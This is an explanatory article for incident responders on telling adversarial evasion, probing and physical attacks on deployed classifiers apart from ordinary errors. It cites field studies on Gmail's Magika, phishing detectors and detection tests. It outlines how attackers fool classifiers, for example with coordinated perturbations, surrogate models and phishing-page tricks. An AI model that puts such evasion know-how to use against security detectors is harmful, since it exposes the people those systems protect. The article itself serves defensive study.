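# Recognising and measuring adversarial attacks on deployed classifiers: evasion, probing and physical adversarial examples

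## Deployed classifiers, decision boundaries and attacks on inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, a malware scanner sorts files into malicious and harmless, and a car's vision system sorts road signs by type. Developers build most modern classifiers by machine learning, which means they fit a model to labelled examples and then deploy it on unlabelled inputs. Some of those inputs come from people who want the classifier to be wrong. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or designed so that the classifier misclassifies it, although its true class has not changed. For example, an attacker may alter a malicious file so that a scanner classifies it as harmless, but the file still does its damage.

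The person or team investigating a suspected attack on a deployed system, called the responder here, may face three kinds of event. In an evasion attack, someone gives a deployed model inputs made to fool it, without altering the model. In a probing campaign, someone sends a planned series of queries to learn how the model responds, usually to prepare an evasion or to copy the model. A physical adversarial example is an object, marking or light designed to cause a misclassification through the system's own sensor, such as a sticker on a road sign. Innocent events can look like any of these, since classifiers make ordinary mistakes, customers send long runs of test queries, and road signs get dirty. The responder therefore needs to determine whether the event was an attack and, if it was, which other inputs the classifier would get wrong in the same way.

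### The model and the system around it

A deployed model is one part of a larger system. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, describe the usual sequence. An input arrives, perhaps from a camera or an upload form, and preprocessing steps rescale it, filter it or extract features from it. The model then produces an output, and later steps turn that output into a decision. These steps may compare a score with a threshold, apply further rules or pass the case to a human analyst. Some inputs never reach a model. In network intrusion detection, for example, traffic that matches a known attack signature is often handled without machine learning.

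The chain matters to a responder because the component that gave the wrong answer may not be the one that the attacker fooled. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this on Gmail in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Gmail first checks an attachment for signatures of known malware. File-type identifiers, including a model named Magika, then route the file to a scanner for its type. Magika reads only the first, middle and last 512 bytes. Changing 13 bytes of a malware sample made Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases, which could send the file to the wrong scanner. A responder who examined only that scanner would have found nothing wrong with it. Google has since deployed a hardened model, which a well-resourced attacker can fool 20% of the time by changing 50 bytes.

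Preprocessing also determines how much of an attacker's change reaches the model. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes attackers who can alter data after the preprocessing filters from those who can alter only the filters' input, and treats the second, weaker type as more realistic. A filter can cancel a small change, but an attacker who accounts for the filter can design a change that survives it.

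### Scores, decision regions and distance

For each input, a typical model computes a score for every class, and the system reports the class with the highest score, called the hard label. If there are only two classes, a single score is enough. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues write this score as a function g(x) and classify the input x as legitimate if g(x) is below zero and as malicious otherwise.

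A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. All the points that a classifier gives the same label make up that label's decision region. The decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) defines it precisely as the set of points for which every neighbourhood, however small, contains inputs with different labels.

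Two measures of the size of a change are in common use. If a change adds δ₁ to the first number in the list, δ₂ to the second and so on, then

- its ℓ2 size is √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary straight-line distance;
- its ℓ∞ size is the largest single |δᵢ|, however many of the other numbers change.

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ measures can rank the same two changes in opposite order. Altering one pixel by 0.5 has an ℓ2 size of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ size of 0.5. Altering all 10,000 pixels by 0.01 has an ℓ2 size of 1 but an ℓ∞ size of only 0.01. The boundary distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, so it depends on the measure used. A formula gives this distance exactly for a linear model, but the responder has to estimate it for other models.

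Burfitt and colleagues define an adversarial example at distance ε as any input within ε of the original that the classifier labels differently. This definition suits geometric analysis but is too broad for an investigation because it ignores the input's true class. If a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8, the classifier should change its label. An investigator must therefore establish the input's true class before using its position relative to the boundary as evidence.

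### Evasion, poisoning and theft

The standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) document AI 100-2, whose current edition dates from March 2025. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), as the document is titled, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Evasion happens after deployment and violates the integrity of the model's answers. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data or the model during training, so the system is already compromised when it is deployed. In model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, the attacker leaves the answers correct and uses them to reconstruct the model. The taxonomy has no separate heading for probing, but it lists query access among an attacker's capabilities. It classes physical attacks as a type of evasion.

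Evasion is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research to 2004, when two groups studying spam filters showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could fool a linear classifier while leaving the message readable. In 2013, two teams independently framed the search for such changes as an optimisation problem. Biggio and colleagues applied this approach to detectors of malicious PDF files. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) applied it to deep networks that recognise images and coined the term "adversarial examples".

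Szegedy's team looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a chosen wrong label, which leaves the altered input just across the boundary. Biggio's team fixed a maximum distance from the original and looked for the lowest malicious score within it, because a defender can move the threshold slightly and catch an input that barely crosses the boundary. An adversarial example may therefore be misclassified with very high confidence, so a responder can't treat a confident score as evidence that an input is unaltered.

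### What the attacker knows and may change

An attacker with white-box access knows the model completely, including its parameters, and can calculate how each part of the input affects the score. An attacker with score access can send queries and see the resulting scores, while one with label-only access sees only the hard label. Researchers call both score access and label-only access "black-box", but the term overstates the attacker's ignorance. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone attacking a classifier of animal pictures knows that the inputs are pixels and that the training data showed animals.

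Real attackers' access varies from system to system. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners and found that organisations generally either let people query a model and read its outputs or give no access at all. They also found that academic researchers assume attackers can make more queries than is possible in practice. Apruzzese and colleagues describe "invisible" systems, whose ordinary users may not learn whether or when the model made a decision about them. White-box access does occur, however. The version of Magika that Google had published as open source shared its parameters with the one running in Gmail.

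Few attackers are known to use such access for sophisticated methods. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker evading an intrusion detector by using the model's gradients (the calculated effect of each input on the score). Nasr and colleagues likewise count very few such cases on any production system, and give the usual explanation that cruder methods are easier. Responders may therefore see evasions that don't look like the examples in research papers.

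An attacker without white-box access can build a surrogate model, which copies or approximates the target, and use it to prepare inputs offline. The attacker gathers data resembling the target's, labels it with the target's answers where those are available, and trains the surrogate on it. This works because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. In tests on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues fed examples made for one model to five others and recorded error rates between 2% and 87%, depending on the pair. An attacker who trained a surrogate on data from elsewhere may have sent the target no queries before the attack, so a query log with no sign of probing does not rule out the use of a surrogate.

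The perturbation budget is the assumed limit on how much an attacker can change an input, for instance an ℓ∞ size of 0.01. For images, the budget keeps the change too small to alter what a person would see. That reason doesn't apply to malware, because no person judges the file by looking at it. Nasr and colleagues observe that a file with 1,000 altered bytes is as good an attack as one with ten if it still does its damage. They nevertheless count the altered bytes as a rough measure of how hard the attack was.

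Finally, an adaptive attacker knows or guesses the defence and changes the attack to suit. Researchers take such attackers seriously because many published defences have failed against them. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented 13 published defences. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) object that the usual test goes too far, since it gives the attacker unlimited and unobserved access to an isolated model. Their example is a published attack on a hospital's detector of improper access to patient records. The attack assumes that a doctor or nurse has full knowledge of the detector and that no one noticed how they got it. They argue that an attacker on a real system has to do reconnaissance first, which leaves traces. This is a good objection when the whole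 system is being assessed, and it is why query logs deserve attention, but a detector tested only against attackers unaware of it has still not been shown to withstand adaptive ones.

### Why small designed changes succeed

A linear classifier illustrates the mechanism. Its score is g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where each weight wᵢ sets how strongly the input number xᵢ counts and b is a constant. Suppose there are 10,000 input numbers, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, the current score is 1, and the boundary is at 0.

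An attacker who knows the signs of the weights lowers each input value by 0.01 where the weight is positive and raises it by 0.01 where the weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so all 10,000 changes lower it by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, and the input reaches the boundary.

If the signs are chosen at random instead, each input still moves by 0.01, so the change is the same size as before: 0.01 in ℓ∞ and 1 in ℓ2. But about half of the pushes go up and half go down, so they nearly cancel. The typical net movement (the standard deviation) is √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved. Random signs would reach the boundary only if all 10,000 were right, which has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

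The gap between the effects of coordinated and random changes grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if n inputs have weights of average size m and each moves by ε, a coordinated change shifts the score by εmn. Random changes shift it only in proportion to √n. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for a linear classifier in d dimensions, a change in a random direction has to be about √d times the ℓ2 boundary distance before the label changes. In the example with 10,000 inputs, that means an ℓ2 size of about 100 instead of 1. They also showed that an attacker who can search only within k randomly chosen directions needs about √(d/k) times the boundary distance. With 100 of the 10,000 directions, the factor is only 10, so partial control of the input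 is still dangerous.

Experiments on handwritten digits show the same gap. Szegedy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of several models to 0% with designed changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 made the digits hardly readable, but a model still classified 51% of them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise gave almost no protection against designed changes. A network with no special training misclassified 89.4% of their designed examples, while networks trained on noise of the same maximum size as the designed changes misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

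Researchers disagree about how far the linear account explains deep networks. A common type of deep network is made up of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of them, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the image. The arithmetic above is thus exact only for linear models. The evidence that designed changes are more effective than random ones is stronger, because Szegedy's team measured the difference directly and Fawzi's team extended its own proof to slightly curved boundaries. A classifier's tolerance of heavy random noise is therefore weak evidence of how close an input lies to the boundary.

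### True and false positive rates

Responders usually find suspect inputs with automated detectors, which flag single inputs or sequences of queries. A detector's true positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent inputs or sequences it flags. Making the detector more sensitive raises both rates, so measuring its performance requires reporting the two together.

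Because attacks are usually rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a service receives a million innocent inputs and 100 attacks a day, and its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 90 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If the false positive rate were 0.01%, there would be 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be real.

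## Telling an attack from an ordinary failure

An alarm, or a customer's complaint about a wrong answer, can have several explanations. The classifier may have made an ordinary error on an input much like those in its training data. The input may be ambiguous, so that people would also disagree about its class. The inputs in general may have changed since training, for example because a company redesigned its logo or snow started to cover road signs. Researchers call this distribution shift. A camera or software may have failed, or someone may have attacked the system.

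Each explanation predicts a different pattern of events:

| Explanation | Timing | Source | Replaying the input | Who gains | Related inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Scattered, at a steady rate | Any user | Same error | No one in particular | A few similar inputs fail |
| Ambiguous input | Scattered | Any user | Same answer, often by a small margin | No one in particular | People disagree about them too |
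| Distribution shift | Begins with a change in the world and persists | Many unrelated users | Same error | Usually no one | Most inputs of the new kind fail |
| Software or sensor fault | Begins with an update or a breakdown | Everyone on the affected version or device | Error disappears on a sound copy | No one | Unrelated inputs fail as well |
| Attack | Follows the attacker's plans, sometimes after probing | A few accounts, or many that share an owner | Same error, if the raw input survives | The sender or an associate | The unaltered original gets the right answer |

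These are only tendencies, and an attacker can imitate some of the innocent patterns, for instance by spreading inputs over many accounts and weeks.

Asking who gains from an error is more useful in systems where errors normally help no one. If a cheque reader keeps misreading amounts in favour of one account holder, for example, the cause may be an attack. The question is less useful for a spam filter, because every message the filter misses helps a spammer, whether the spammer designed it to get through or was just lucky.

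A quick way to find a fault is to replay the raw input through a sound copy of the same model version. If the copy classifies it correctly, something outside the model probably went wrong. But a whole system is harder to replay than a model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences as four layers, which check in turn for automated behaviour, illegitimate access, abnormal activity and prohibited content. The layers share information, so an account that one layer flags as slightly suspicious may get a lower rate limit from another. The same post can therefore be treated differently at different times, and a responder who reruns only the content classifier may fail to reproduce the original decision even though nothing is broken.

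The most informative comparison is between the suspicious input and its unaltered original, if the responder can find it. Suppose a scanner catches a known malicious file but misses a new version that differs only in bytes that don't affect what the file does. An ordinary error is then much less likely, because the sender had little reason to make the change except to evade the scanner. Tests on the suspicious input itself can add evidence.

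A classifier can miss a malicious input because of ordinary distribution shift. When a bank changes its logo and phishers copy the new one, a detector trained on the old logo may miss their pages. The phishers meant to deceive the bank's customers, but they may never have thought about the detector. A responder has to establish separately whether they meant to deceive customers and whether they meant to evade the detector, because only the intent to evade makes the event an evasion attack.

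### How much evidence a rare attack requires

When attacks are rare, most alarms are false, so a flag alone is seldom enough to establish that an attack occurred. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, 10 of them adversarial, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. On an average day, the detector flags 9.5 adversarial inputs and about 10,000 benign ones, so about 0.1% of the flagged inputs are adversarial.

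Odds make it easier to add further evidence. Before any flag, the odds that an input is adversarial are 10 to 999,990, or about 1 to 100,000. A sign's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it appears on attacks than on innocent inputs. The flag's ratio is 95% / 1% = 95, and multiplying the odds by this gives 95 to 100,000, or 0.00095. If the responder then finds a second, independent sign with a ratio of 100, the odds become 0.095, which is a probability of 0.095 / 1.095, or about 9%. An innocent explanation is still about ten times as likely as an attack. A third independent sign with a ratio of 100 would raise the probability of an attack to about 90%.

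Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signs are independent, so the second sign must be as rare among innocent inputs that the detector has flagged as among innocent inputs in general. Often it is more common among the flagged ones. If the detector flags inputs that look unlike the training data, and the second sign is a low confidence score, a blurred photograph is likely to show both. Suppose the second sign appears on 50% of attacks and 0.5% of all innocent inputs, a ratio of 100, but on 25% of innocent inputs that the detector has flagged. Its ratio after a flag is only 50% / 25% = 2, and the probability of an attack rises from about 0.1% to about 0.2%.

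Evidence of an attack is more likely to be independent of the detector if it comes from a different source, such as account records or a payment to the sender. An analyst's opinion may not be independent if the analyst already knows that the detector flagged the input.

The starting figure of 10 attacks in a million is also an assumption, and it matters as much as the evidence does. If the figure were 1,000 in a million, a single flag would give the 9% probability that took two signs before. Public records offer little help in choosing a figure. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". This suggests that reported attacks are rare, but people can't report attacks they don't recognise. A responder can learn more from the system's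 own circumstances, starting with who could submit inputs. Grosse and colleagues found that some organisations let no outsider query their models, which makes an outside attack less plausible.

### What uncertain outputs turned out to be

Apruzzese and colleagues examined a large set of real anomalies from a commercial phishing detector. The detector applies several image classifiers to a screenshot of a web page to find features such as company logos and login forms, and gives the page a confidence score for phishing. If the score is inconclusive, a security analyst reviews the page.

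The team limited its search to the 40 domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and was uncertain about 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers checked these screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped after finding 100 candidates, about 2% of the 4,600 they had inspected. The rest were unlike anything in the training data. Some showed a new logo, for example, and others imitated sites such as Netflix that keep changing their background.

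The 100 candidates used simple tricks, and some pages combined several:

| Change to the page | Pages |
|---|---|
| Altered style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
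| Masking | 3 |

Phishers have for decades used tricks such as cropping, blurring and stretching to make the text in images harder for software to read. The team concluded that phishers do try to evade image classifiers, but probably without calculating gradients. It conceded that no one could prove this from the pages alone, since an investigator would have to ask the attacker to be certain how a page was made.

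About 4,500 of the 4,600 pages were unusual inputs that received low-confidence answers, yet showed no sign of designed evasion. This is good evidence that neither feature establishes intent. It is weaker evidence about how phishers evade detectors in general. The researchers chose their candidates by eye, so they could easily have overlooked changes too small to see. They also looked only at pages the detector classified with low confidence, which excludes any it classified as harmless with high confidence.

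A follow-up study, *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023), shows how a successful attack could escape notice in this way. It describes a security company's detector that scores how closely a page resembles the sites of known brands. The detector treats high-scoring pages as phishing and low-scoring ones as harmless. Analysts review those in between to avoid false alarms and to collect difficult examples for improving the detector. The researchers received hundreds of these in-between pages, all of which the analysts had confirmed as phishing. Most were crude imitations that a person would probably have found suspicious.

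A middling score from this detector can come from careless copying as easily as from deliberate evasion. A phisher who changes a page enough to bring its score below the lower threshold produces no anomaly, because the detector records the page as an ordinary harmless one. The study nevertheless calls every phishing page that got past the stricter threshold "adversarial", whether or not anyone designed it to do so. Counts of "adversarial" pages from different studies may therefore measure different things.

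Responders usually learn about attacks the classifier missed from an outside source, such as a victim's report. They can also audit a random sample of accepted inputs, but this is slow when attacks are rare. If 10 inputs in a million are adversarial and all of them get through, an analyst who checks 1,000 accepted inputs a day will find one about every 100 days.

### A larger field study

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. They ran six research detectors on all of them and a seventh on a sample, then reviewed 1,000 misses by hand for each of the six. Four of the six rely mainly on recognising logos, and for three of those four, visible differences such as a missing logo, added text or a changed background accounted for more than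 half of the misses. This broadly agrees with the earlier finding that phishers use simple methods, although the detectors were research models and not a commercial system.

The study also tested whether distribution shift explained the misses. The detectors compare each page with a reference list of brand images, so the team added newer images to the list and ran the detectors again. On 312,355 pages imitating brands in the list, the number missed by one detector, Phishpedia, fell by 53%, from 79,783 to 37,576. Another, PhishIntention, improved by less than 2%. An outdated list therefore explained much of Phishpedia's failure but little of PhishIntention's. Correcting a suspected cause and counting the remaining errors is more informative than inspecting the errors alone. The paper counts outdated logos among the phishers' evasion strategies, but a phisher who had merely copied an old page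 would have caused the same misses.

Ji and colleagues also found pages whose logos looked right to a person but scored below the detector's similarity threshold, which they say could indicate adversarial manipulation. For Phishpedia, 190 of the 206 such pages scored between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83. This is weak evidence that attackers altered the logos to evade detection. The team selected only pages that the detector missed, so every score had to be below the threshold, and a good copy that is missed will tend to score only a little below it. To establish manipulation, the team would need to show that these scores differ from those of innocently degraded copies, such as compressed images.

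Their own experiments suggest that phishers have little need for subtle changes to a logo. The team took screenshots of genuine sites and paired them with lookalike web addresses. Phishpedia flagged 68% of these pages when the logo was unaltered, 59% after subtle, calculated changes to it, 53% after visible changes, and 11% when the logo was removed.

### Excusable errors

The kind of mistake is another possible clue. An error is excusable if the input lies so near the true class boundary that a person might make the same mistake. The true class boundary is where the correct label changes, which may differ from the classifier's decision boundary. A handwritten figure halfway between a 3 and an 8 lies near the true boundary. A clear 3 that a classifier labels as an 8 is on the wrong side of the decision boundary but far from the true one.

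Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, measured how often each kind of error occurs. They used images of curves, which a classifier had to sort by whether the curve crossed itself. Because a program drew each curve from a short list of parameters, it could compute the correct label. The researchers could therefore start from any image and search for the smallest parameter change that altered the correct label, to estimate the image's distance from the true boundary.

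A classifier trained on about 66 million images labelled 98.75% of test images correctly. Only 6% of all test images lay within the smallest measured distance of the true boundary, but 53% of the misclassified ones did. Most ordinary errors were excusable by this standard.

The researchers then attacked the classifier by changing pixels directly. Changes that were very hard to see reduced its accuracy to 12.86%, and the resulting errors were spread across all distances from the true boundary, much like images in general. When the researchers changed only the parameters, so that each altered image was still a properly drawn curve, accuracy never fell below 94.8%, and the errors tended to lie closer to the true boundary than typical images.

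These figures give a rough estimate of how strong the clue is. If adversarial errors are spread like images in general, about 6% of them lie very near the true boundary, compared with 53% of ordinary errors. Before accounting for the base rate, an error in that zone is therefore about nine times as likely to come from an ordinary failure as from an attack. A blatant mistake, outside that zone, is only weak evidence of an attack, because about 94% of adversarial errors fall there but so do 47% of ordinary ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.

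The clue is even less useful for some models. When Kindermans and Staats trained a classifier on images with random noise, the errors from pixel attacks clustered near the true boundary, much like ordinary errors. For photographs, no program can compute the true boundary, so a responder can instead show the input to several people without revealing the classifier's answer and see whether they agree. Even if they don't, the event may still be an attack, because an attacker can choose an ambiguous input.

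### Statistical tests for distribution shift

If the responder has many inputs to compare, statistical tests can show whether the inputs have changed since training. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compares several such tests, which share the same basic steps. The responder takes one sample of inputs like the training data and one of recent inputs. Comparing samples in thousands of dimensions is difficult, so the responder usually reduces each input to a few numbers. A statistical test then measures how surprising the difference between the two samples would be if both came from the same distribution.

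One common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which treats each of the numbers separately. For every value z, let F₁(z) be the share of the first sample at or below z, and F₂(z) the share of the second. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

Z = max |F₁(z) − F₂(z)|

Testing K numbers gives K chances of a false alarm. The usual precaution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false alarm rate by K. With 32 numbers and a permitted rate of 5%, the tester reports a shift only if at least one number gives a p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance) below 0.05 / 32 ≈ 0.0016.

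Another method is to train a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to tell old inputs from recent ones. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time on inputs it has not seen. With 1,000 such inputs, evenly divided between old and recent, the standard deviation of its accuracy is √(0.25 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. An accuracy of 55% would be more than three standard deviations above chance, which is strong evidence of a shift.

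The best method in the comparison reduced each input to the outputs of an already trained classifier. It builds on *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), which proposed comparing the distribution of a model's outputs instead of its inputs. This is convenient for a responder because the system's logs may already contain the outputs.

None of these tests can separate a shift from an attack on its own. A positive result means only that the samples differ, and adversarial inputs are one possible cause. Rabanser and colleagues used adversarial examples as one of their simulated shifts, alongside random noise and the removal of images from one class. The tests also compare whole samples, so they cannot show whether a particular input is abnormal. A domain classifier can list the recent inputs it most easily distinguishes from old ones, and people can then label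 these to check whether the deployed model gets them wrong. This gives an investigator somewhere to start, but the inputs at the top of the list could be pages with a redesigned logo or an attacker's inputs.

A negative result doesn't rule out an attack either. The smallest share of inputs the researchers altered was 10%, whereas the service in the earlier calculation received 10 adversarial inputs in a million. Those 10 inputs can change F₂ by at most 0.00001 at any value. In a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of two samples of a million, a gap must be about 200 times as large, or about 0.002, to be significant at the 5% level, even before the Bonferroni correction.

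Many different inputs reduce to the same numbers, so an attacker may also be able to change inputs without changing those numbers. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues don't offer their method as a defence against worst-case attacks. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against the tools that monitor for shift, so a responder shouldn't assume that the classifier and the monitoring tools will fail together.

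### What to classify and preserve

General guidance on AI incidents covers much of the response process but gives little help in telling an attack from an ordinary failure. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sets out steps for responders, who first confirm that an event is a security incident, then classify it and identify the affected components. It lists both model drift (a decline in accuracy as inputs change) and adversarial evasion as failures of performance and robustness, but gives no procedure for telling them apart. Its categories also overlap. The framework uses tape on a speed-limit sign as an example of "model fooling" and puts tampering with a self-driving car's sensor data in a separate category, but either could also count as adversarial evasion.

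The framework's advice on evidence is more useful. It recommends recording the time, the user or machine identity, the input and output, the model's name and version, the confidence score, measures of drift and a session identifier. It also tells responders to make forensic copies, including copies of the model's weights, before they contain the incident. A team that retrains the model or changes a threshold first may be unable to reproduce the error.

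The gaps exist largely because the framework focuses on language models and the search and agent systems built on them. None of its six sample playbooks covers evasion of an image or malware classifier. Its advice on confidence scores is also hard to apply. It treats very low confidence as a possible sign of adversarial influence and unusually high confidence on manipulated inputs as a possible sign of evasion, but a responder can use the second sign only if they already know the input was manipulated.

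For a suspected evasion of a classifier, the responder needs a more specific set of records:

- The raw input exactly as it arrived. Resizing or recompressing an image can destroy a small designed change.
- The preprocessing code and settings, and if possible the processed input. These help to show whether the error began before the model.
- The score for every class and the threshold in force. The final label alone doesn't show how close the decision was.
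- The exact model version and a copy of its parameters, since an update may change the answer on replay.
- The results of other components, such as signature checks, rate limits and human reviews. In the Gmail case, the component that the attacker fooled was the one that chose the scanner.
- Account, session and network data, with accurate times. These help to connect the event with earlier queries and with other accounts.
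- A random sample of ordinary inputs from the same period. Without it, the responder can't tell how often a supposed sign of attack appears on innocent inputs.

Keeping all of this can be expensive. A million images a day, at 200 kilobytes each, take up 200 gigabytes. CoSAI advises organisations to set their retention goals when they design a system, because they may not have the resources to keep everything. One compromise is to keep all raw inputs for a short period, then only the flagged ones and a random 1%. If 10 of each day's million inputs were adversarial, the random 1% would include one only about once every ten days. The sample would still be useful for comparison, but investigators would have to start looking into an unflagged attack before the short period ended.

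## What a single suspicious input can show

Sometimes a responder has only one suspicious input and a copy of the model, with no record of earlier queries. Researchers have proposed many tests for this situation, each of which computes a number from the input and flags the input if the number passes a threshold. The tester usually sets the threshold so that few normal inputs pass it. Some tests measure how the model's answer changes after simple image processing or when random noise is added, and others measure how unusual the model's internal activations are for that input.

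Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs.

### Simplifying the input

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed a test that relies on the fragility of small designed changes. Coarse processing often destroys such a change but leaves a normal image recognisable. The test has five steps:

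1. Run the model on the input and record the probability for each class.
2. Make simplified copies of the input. One method reduces the number of possible values per colour channel, for example from 256 to 32. Another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and a third averages similar patches.
3. Run the model on each copy.
4. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its probabilities and the original ones. The sum is 0 if the two lists are identical, and 2 if each puts all the probability on a different class.
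5. Flag the input if the largest sum exceeds the threshold.

Suppose a model gives an image probabilities of 0.95 for truck, 0.03 for ship and 0.02 for plane. After smoothing, the probabilities are 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05. The score is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.80 + 0.77 + 0.03 = 1.60. This is above the threshold of about 1.14 that Xu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, so the test flags the image. If the probabilities after smoothing had been 0.88, 0.08 and 0.04, the score would have been 0.14 and the image would have passed.

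On CIFAR-10, the test detected 84.5% of successful adversarial examples and flagged 4.9% of normal images. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 17, which is too low to establish a rare attack on its own. Detection varied widely by attack method, from every example for some to only 21% for the fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest and simplest. Xu and colleagues suspect that this method's larger changes to the image survive the processing. The rates for individual attacks are rough because each is based on only about 50 test images.

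### Measuring how unusual the input looks inside the model

A deep network processes an input in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called features. An adversarial image may look normal to a person and still produce unusual features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each feature normally varies. Their score is

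M(x) = max over classes c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the input's list of features, μ_c is the average list for training images of class c, and Σ is a matrix that records how the features vary around their class averages. A very negative score means the input is far from every class. Because of Σ, the same difference counts for more on a feature that normally varies little. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 4 and 0.5, an input that differs from the class average by 4 on only the first feature has a squared distance of (4/4)² = 1, while one that differs by 4 on only the second has a squared distance of (4/0.5)² = 64.

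Lee and colleagues combined the scores from several layers. On one CIFAR-10 network, they detected 95.8% of examples from a strong attack while accepting 95% of normal images. But they designed the score to find any abnormal input, and in a similar test it also detected 90.9% of photographs from an unrelated collection. A responder who finds a large distance knows that the input is unusual, but the cause could equally be distribution shift.

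Local intrinsic dimensionality is a different measure of the same features. It estimates how many directions the data spread out in around an input. On a flat sheet of evenly scattered points, doubling the radius of a circle multiplies the number of points inside by 2² = 4, while in a solid block, doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies it by 2³ = 8. The growth rate therefore reveals the dimension. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k between the input and its k nearest neighbours in a sample of normal data:

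LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k)]

If an input's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, its estimated local intrinsic dimensionality is about 1.7. If they are at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the estimate is about 12.5, because the number of neighbours rises much more steeply with distance. Ma and colleagues expected adversarial inputs to have high values because an attacker can change an image in every available direction, whereas natural images vary in far fewer. They found significantly higher values for five kinds of attack, but they used each attack's default settings and didn't look for the strongest version.

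Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that the measure was ineffective against adversarial examples prepared on a different network. An attacker who uses a surrogate model could therefore evade this test without knowing that it exists.

### Adding random noise

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, took an image of a 0 and made adversarial versions that a model classified as each of the other digits. They then generated 10,000 random variants of each adversarial image, changing every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For most of the adversarial images, the model classified a majority of the variants as 0, the correct digit.

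Region-based classification replaces the model's answer for an input with a majority vote of its answers across a region around that input. The region is enlarged in steps until the vote becomes less accurate than the original model on normal images, then reduced by one step. Attacks that had always succeeded against the original model succeeded less than 20% of the time on MNIST and less than 7% on CIFAR-10. When the attackers adapted by making larger changes to the images, their success rate on MNIST rose to as much as 64%.

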